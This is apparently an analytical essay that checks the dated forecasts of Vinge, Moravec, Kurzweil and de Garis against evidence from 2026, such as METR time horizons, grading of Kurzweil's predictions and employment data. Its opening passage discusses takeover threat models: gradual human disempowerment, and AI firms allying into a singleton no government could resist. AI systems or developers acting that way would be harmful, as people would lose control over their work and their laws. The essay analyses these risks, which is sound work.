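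The single-winner argument can make this case look safer than it is. Someone who watches only for a project that is pulling ahead will see a healthy market, even as people lose their work and then their influence over the law. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that humans could permanently lose control through such small steps without any AI seizing power. Bostrom's 2004 paper covers this danger better than his definition of a decisive advantage does, because the paper's scenario doesn't require any competitor to pull ahead. The firms could also form an alliance that no government could resist, which would turn a world of many successors into a singleton.

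Vinge, Kurzweil and de Garis all expected somebody to break a global ban. In the growth model, the violator could gain a longer lead than it would in an open race. Suppose capability doubles every month and the leading projects are a month apart, so the leader is twice as capable as the next. If a ban stops every open project but not the hidden ones, and the violator's nearest hidden rival is a year behind, the violator is about 4,000 times as capable as that rival. But secrecy also makes it harder to get chips and staff. If that lengthens the doubling time to six months, the same one-year lead makes the violator only 4 times as capable.

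A weak ban could therefore create a single winner or prevent one, depending on whether it does more to slow the violators or to reduce their number. Enforcement that concentrates on large computing facilities would slow them, which would also give inspectors more time to find whoever was still working. A ban that everyone obeyed because violators were reliably punished would come close to being a singleton itself, since Bostrom counted strong global norms that include their own enforcement as one form of singleton. Such a ban would need to extend beyond Earth as soon as anybody could build the machines there.

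## How the forecasts stand in 2026

Nobody can yet say who, if anyone, will win a race to superhuman machines, but the four writers put dates on many of their claims, and a good number of those dates have passed. Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising success within the next thirty. Vinge therefore named specific calendar years, 2005 to 2030, so that his forecast would not be postponed in the same way.

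### Claims with a date

| Forecast | Date due | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vinge: intelligence greater than human | 2005–2030 | Open. AI beats people at many kinds of work but still trails them at some |
| Moravec: the computing power of a brain for $1,000 | 2020s | Roughly met in 2025, after inflation |
| Moravec's first generation: general-purpose robots at work and in some homes | 2000–2010 | Missed. The robots that sold well did one job each |
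| Moravec's second generation: robots that learn on the job | 2010–2020 | Missed outside laboratories |
| Moravec's third generation: robots that rehearse in simulation | 2020–2030 | Open. Developers train robots in simulation, mostly before delivery |
| Moravec's fourth generation: reasoning and language | 2030–2040 | Largely here already, but in software without a body |
| Kurzweil: the computing power of a brain for $4,000 | 2019 | Missed by a factor of about 300 |
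| Kurzweil: reliable household robots everywhere | 2019 | Missed |
| Kurzweil: neural implants in most people | 2020s | Open, but very unlikely |
| Kurzweil: human-level AI | 2029 | Open and plausible |
| De Garis: one bit of information on each atom | About 2020 | Done once in a laboratory, but not in any product |

De Garis dated his war to late in the century, so it is not yet due.

Whether hardware has caught up with the brain depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power one uses. Moravec's was 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second. Nvidia's RTX 5090 graphics card, which went on sale in January 2025 for $1,999, or close to $1,000 in 1998 dollars, performs about 10<sup>14</sup> ordinary arithmetic operations a second. The price excludes the computer the card needs, and an arithmetic operation is not quite the same as one of Moravec's instructions, but his forecast was right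 to within the accuracy of his method.

Kurzweil's 1999 figure for the brain was 200 times as high, at 2 × 10<sup>16</sup>. In 2019, $4,000 at 1999 prices would have bought about five of Nvidia's best consumer cards, which together were about 300 times too slow, or about 40 times too slow counting the less precise arithmetic that neural networks use. In the Christian Science Monitor's 1999 interview *'Human' machines*, Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to match the brain between 2020 and 2025. The card that met Moravec's forecast falls short of this one by a factor of about 200.

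In 2017 IBM researchers did store a bit on a single atom of the metal holmium, using a special microscope and extreme cold. But the largest solid-state drive on sale in 2020 held 100 terabytes, less than a billionth of what de Garis expected a hand-held device to hold. This missed forecast is weak evidence about whether machines will overtake people, because today's AI runs on ordinary chips in very large buildings.

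Vinge's window for the Singularity has four years left. In the abstract of his 1993 paper, he predicted more boldly that the means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, a period that ended in March 2023. He also wrote that if the Singularity were not coming, hardware progress would level off in the early 2000s because engineers could not automate the growing complexity of chip design. Individual processors did stop getting much faster in about 2005, but mainly because of heat. Manufacturers responded by putting more processors side by side. Computing power per dollar kept rising, and the new arrangement turned out to suit neural networks very well.

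Whether Kurzweil's 2029 forecast comes true depends on how demanding the Turing test is. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Jones and Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time. The judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73 per cent of the time when it was told to adopt a persona. Kurzweil's 2002 bet with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor set a harder test, in which each judge spends two hours with each candidate.

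### Marking Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil's 1999 book contained hundreds of predictions, enough for others to assess systematically. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the predictions about 2009 into 172 statements and had nine volunteers rate them as true, weakly true, weakly false or false, with the option to say they could not decide. A separate group rated the predictions through Youtopia, a volunteering website.

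Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford, repeated the exercise in 2020 with 105 statements about 2019. This time 34 people sent in ratings, and 24 of them rated every statement.

| Raters | Year predicted | Statements | True or weakly true | Undecided | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 172 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
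| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 105 | 24% | 10% | 65% |

Half of the ratings of the predictions for 2019 were an outright "false". Every rater rejected the same five predictions, all about virtual reality or lifelike calls, including one that a fully convincing artificial sense of touch would be widely available. The prediction they rated most accurate was that society would still have an underclass. They also gave high ratings to the less obvious prediction that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption while databases recorded almost everything they did.

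Kurzweil graded himself far more generously. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (Kurzweil, 2010), he counted 147 predictions for 2009 and judged 115 entirely correct, 17 partly correct and 3 wrong. He called the other 12 "essentially correct" because he expected them to come true within a year or two. He added those to the 115 to get a score of 86 per cent.

His allowance for lateness explains little of the gap. Without the 12 near misses, his score would still be 78 per cent, almost twice the 42 per cent that Armstrong's volunteers gave him. Counting every statement they could not decide on as true would raise their figure to only 54 per cent. He also divided the text into 147 predictions, while they used 172, which may account for some of the rest.

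Most of it probably comes from how Kurzweil interpreted his own predictions. He had predicted that personal computers would commonly be embedded in clothing and jewellery, and he marked this correct partly because people carried devices in their shirt pockets and wore iPods on their sleeves. He also marked correct his prediction that most portable computers would have no keyboard, arguing that music players and cameras are portable computers. Few readers in 1999 would have understood either prediction that way.

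Some of Kurzweil's complaints about other people who graded his predictions are fair. Apps that translate speech went on sale for phones during 2009, and a volunteer who had never seen one might well have marked his prediction of them false. He also argued that his critics thought his predictions were decades or centuries off, not just a few years early. If a machine passes the Turing test in 2033, he will lose his bet with Kapor, but he thinks his view of the future will still have been essentially correct.

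That is a good answer to somebody who says "never", but a weaker defence of a date, and Kurzweil had a reason to care about dates. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* recounts that he began studying the pace of technology because businesses often fail by releasing a working product at the wrong time. An inventor who relied on an "essentially correct" forecast could go bankrupt waiting for the market.

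The fall from 42 to 24 per cent suggests that Kurzweil's predictions got worse as they reached further ahead, although different people did the rating. Many of the failed predictions may only have been early. A commenter on Armstrong's results observed that live captions and usable translation apps had arrived only shortly before 2020, and that Kurzweil had generally done better on software than on hardware or biology. Most of the predictions describe things that stay true once they become true, so the predictions for 2019 should score higher if someone rates them again in 2029.

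These percentages do not show how good a forecaster Kurzweil is, because nobody tested other forecasters in the same way. The statements also vary greatly in difficulty, yet each counts equally in the total. For example, he predicted that drivers would use intelligent roads for long journeys and that local roads would still be conventional. One rater marked the first prediction false and the second true. Anybody could have got the second right by expecting nothing to change.

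### Conversation before housework

Moravec expected his first robots to work in factories, warehouses and offices, and then to become cheap enough for some households, perhaps with a housecleaning program included. The computing power he thought they needed arrived on schedule. Desktop processors passed the 1,000 MIPS he required for the first generation by about 2000, and the 30,000 MIPS for the second before 2010.

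The predicted robots did not follow, and the most successful household robot of those years was a vacuum cleaner. By July 2025 Amazon had a million robots in its warehouses, but it had built most of them for particular jobs, such as carrying shelves. In October 2025 the company 1X began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home, with the first deliveries planned for 2026. For chores Neo had not yet learned, 1X offered to have a person control it remotely, supplying the visual perception and manual skill that Moravec had expected robots to have by 2010.

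Language and reasoning, which he had scheduled for the 2030s, came before physical skills. AI systems with no experience of handling objects now write large programs and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

This order fits Moravec's observation that reasoning is easier for machines than seeing and moving. He explained that animals have depended on sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have evolved to do both very well. Abstract thought is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not very good at it. On that basis alone, one would expect machines to match human reasoning long before they could tidy a kitchen as well as a person.

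Moravec put reasoning last because he was describing a robot. He expected reasoning programs to keep improving separately and to become "quite superhuman" by the 2030s, but in 1993 they could use only small amounts of tidy information that people had prepared. A robot's cameras produced far too much noisy data. Robots would first have to learn to turn what they saw into an orderly model of the room, which the reasoning program could then use.

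Moravec thought language would need that model too. A robot told that water is running into the bath could simulate the bath filling up and go to turn off the tap. He admitted that a machine working only with words could do the same if it had a sentence saying that baths overflow. But it would need an indefinite number of such sentences, and he thought a few general principles in a simulator would work better. He did not foresee that the internet would supply the sentences. Developers have since trained language models on trillions of words, and the models have learned a great many everyday facts of this kind.

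That history also suggests that reasoning may have come before movement because people had written so much of it down, in text that was easy to copy, and not because it is inherently easier. Nobody had a comparable record of what hands feel and do while washing up. If robots mainly lack data on movement, they could improve quickly once enough of them are at work collecting it, but they will improve more slowly if movement is hard for the reasons Moravec gave.

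The order also counts against his picture of robots taking the low-paid jobs first and pushing people into better-paid ones. Software that can reason but can't do physical work threatens office jobs first, and programmers who lose their jobs to it may find that the remaining vacancies are in manual trades such as plumbing.

### What the measurements can tell apart

The best-known measure of recent progress is the "time horizon" used by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. It is how long a skilled person would need for a task that a model has a 50% chance of completing. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025. It estimated that horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that rate they would reach 2,000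 hours, about a year of full-time work, in the autumn of 2028.

Such a date would please both Vinge and Kurzweil, but it applies only to a certain kind of task. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did poorly when the work called for judgement. METR had them design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, but this is much harder when nobody will know for months whether a research idea was any good.

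A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks of that length. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's guide to the measure, explains that measuring a horizon for 99 per cent success would require many more tasks, and very short ones. It adds that models perform substantially worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic tests mark it.

OpenAI's own figures suggest how large the difference can be. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 per cent of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. So on real work inside a laboratory, the agents succeeded about half the time on tasks of roughly three hours, a ninth of METR's longest horizon. The comparison is rough, since the models differ and staff choose which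 tasks to hand over. Success also varied by type of work, from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models to users.

In September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern" and was aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Vinge's mechanism depends on automating AI research. Kurzweil and Vinge both predicted fast progress, Kurzweil along a smooth curve and Vinge as a runaway, so fast progress alone doesn't show which of them was right. Better evidence for a runaway would be progress that keeps speeding up because machines are doing the research.

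Some evidence of this comes from Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's finding that the company's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of the increase, and it saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent a further increase. Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, concluded that full recursive self-improvement might be less than a year away.

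This is the most direct support so far for Vinge's mechanism, but outsiders cannot check it properly. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. A single doubling of speed could be the start of a runaway or a one-time gain from handing routine work to machines. Telling which would require several further increases in speed without a matching rise in chips and staff.

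The gap between developers bears on whether there will be one winner or many. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, ahead of the other models that anyone can download. The best of these trail the leading commercial systems by some months. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every 3.6 months, a developer six months behind can handle tasks about a third as long as the leader can. Such a lead is a serious commercial advantage but nowhere near enough to take over the world. So far this looks more like Moravec's competing firms than Bostrom's single project. But the leading companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the public gap may understate the real one, and we cannot tell from the current gap what would happen during a runaway.

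Vinge and Moravec also both expected a loss of work, which employment figures can help test. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to study jobs that AI can do, such as programming and customer service. They found that since late 2022, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 per cent in the occupations most exposed to AI, relative to less exposed ones. They found no similar fall among older workers in the same occupations.

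We would expect this pattern if AI were taking over tasks firms used to give beginners, though higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring in technology could explain part of it. If machines were already replacing people across the economy, output per worker should also be rising sharply. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". Moravec's economy without wages is therefore not visible yet, but this is weak evidence against him because he expected it around the middle of the century.

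Kurzweil's forecast of a human-machine merger has the least support. He told the *Monitor* that during the 2020s most people would have implants to improve their senses, memory and thinking. Neuralink put its first implant into a person in January 2024 and had given implants to 12 people by September 2025, all of them severely paralysed. The implants send signals out of the brain so that these people can control computers by thought, but they do not increase intelligence.

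People have instead joined themselves to machines through a screen, much as Vinge suggested when he wrote about intelligence amplification. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a working year. OpenAI evidently still wants human researchers if it spends this much on AI for each of them, but the figures don't show how long that will last. Directing a team of agents amplifies a person's abilities only while the agents need direction, and after that the company would be paying for a role that is only a formality.

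### Right about when, wrong about how

Kurzweil may well be right about 2029, but AI has advanced differently from how he described in 1999. He correctly predicted that massively parallel neural networks would dominate, but developers got them to work without copying the brain from scans or relying heavily on genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection.

Success in 2029 would be good evidence for the broad claim that cheaper computing brings greater abilities, but it would lend little support to his later forecast of a merger by 2045. The merger depends on tiny machines in the bloodstream and on an understanding of the brain that AI developers did not need.

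Moravec's record is similarly mixed. Neural networks support his claim that better programs follow better hardware, since their basic methods are decades old but became impressive only on much larger computers. The robots he predicted count against the claim, because they lacked the abilities he expected even though the hardware was ready on time. He was about right on when $1,000 would buy a computer with the processing power of a human brain, but by then the machines that could reason were in data centres and did not have robot bodies.

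If machines pass people in one kind of work after another between now and 2030, Vinge will have been right about the timing but may have been wrong about the suddenness, because there may be no single moment when the first superhuman mind appears. People would then have had years of warning, which he did not promise.
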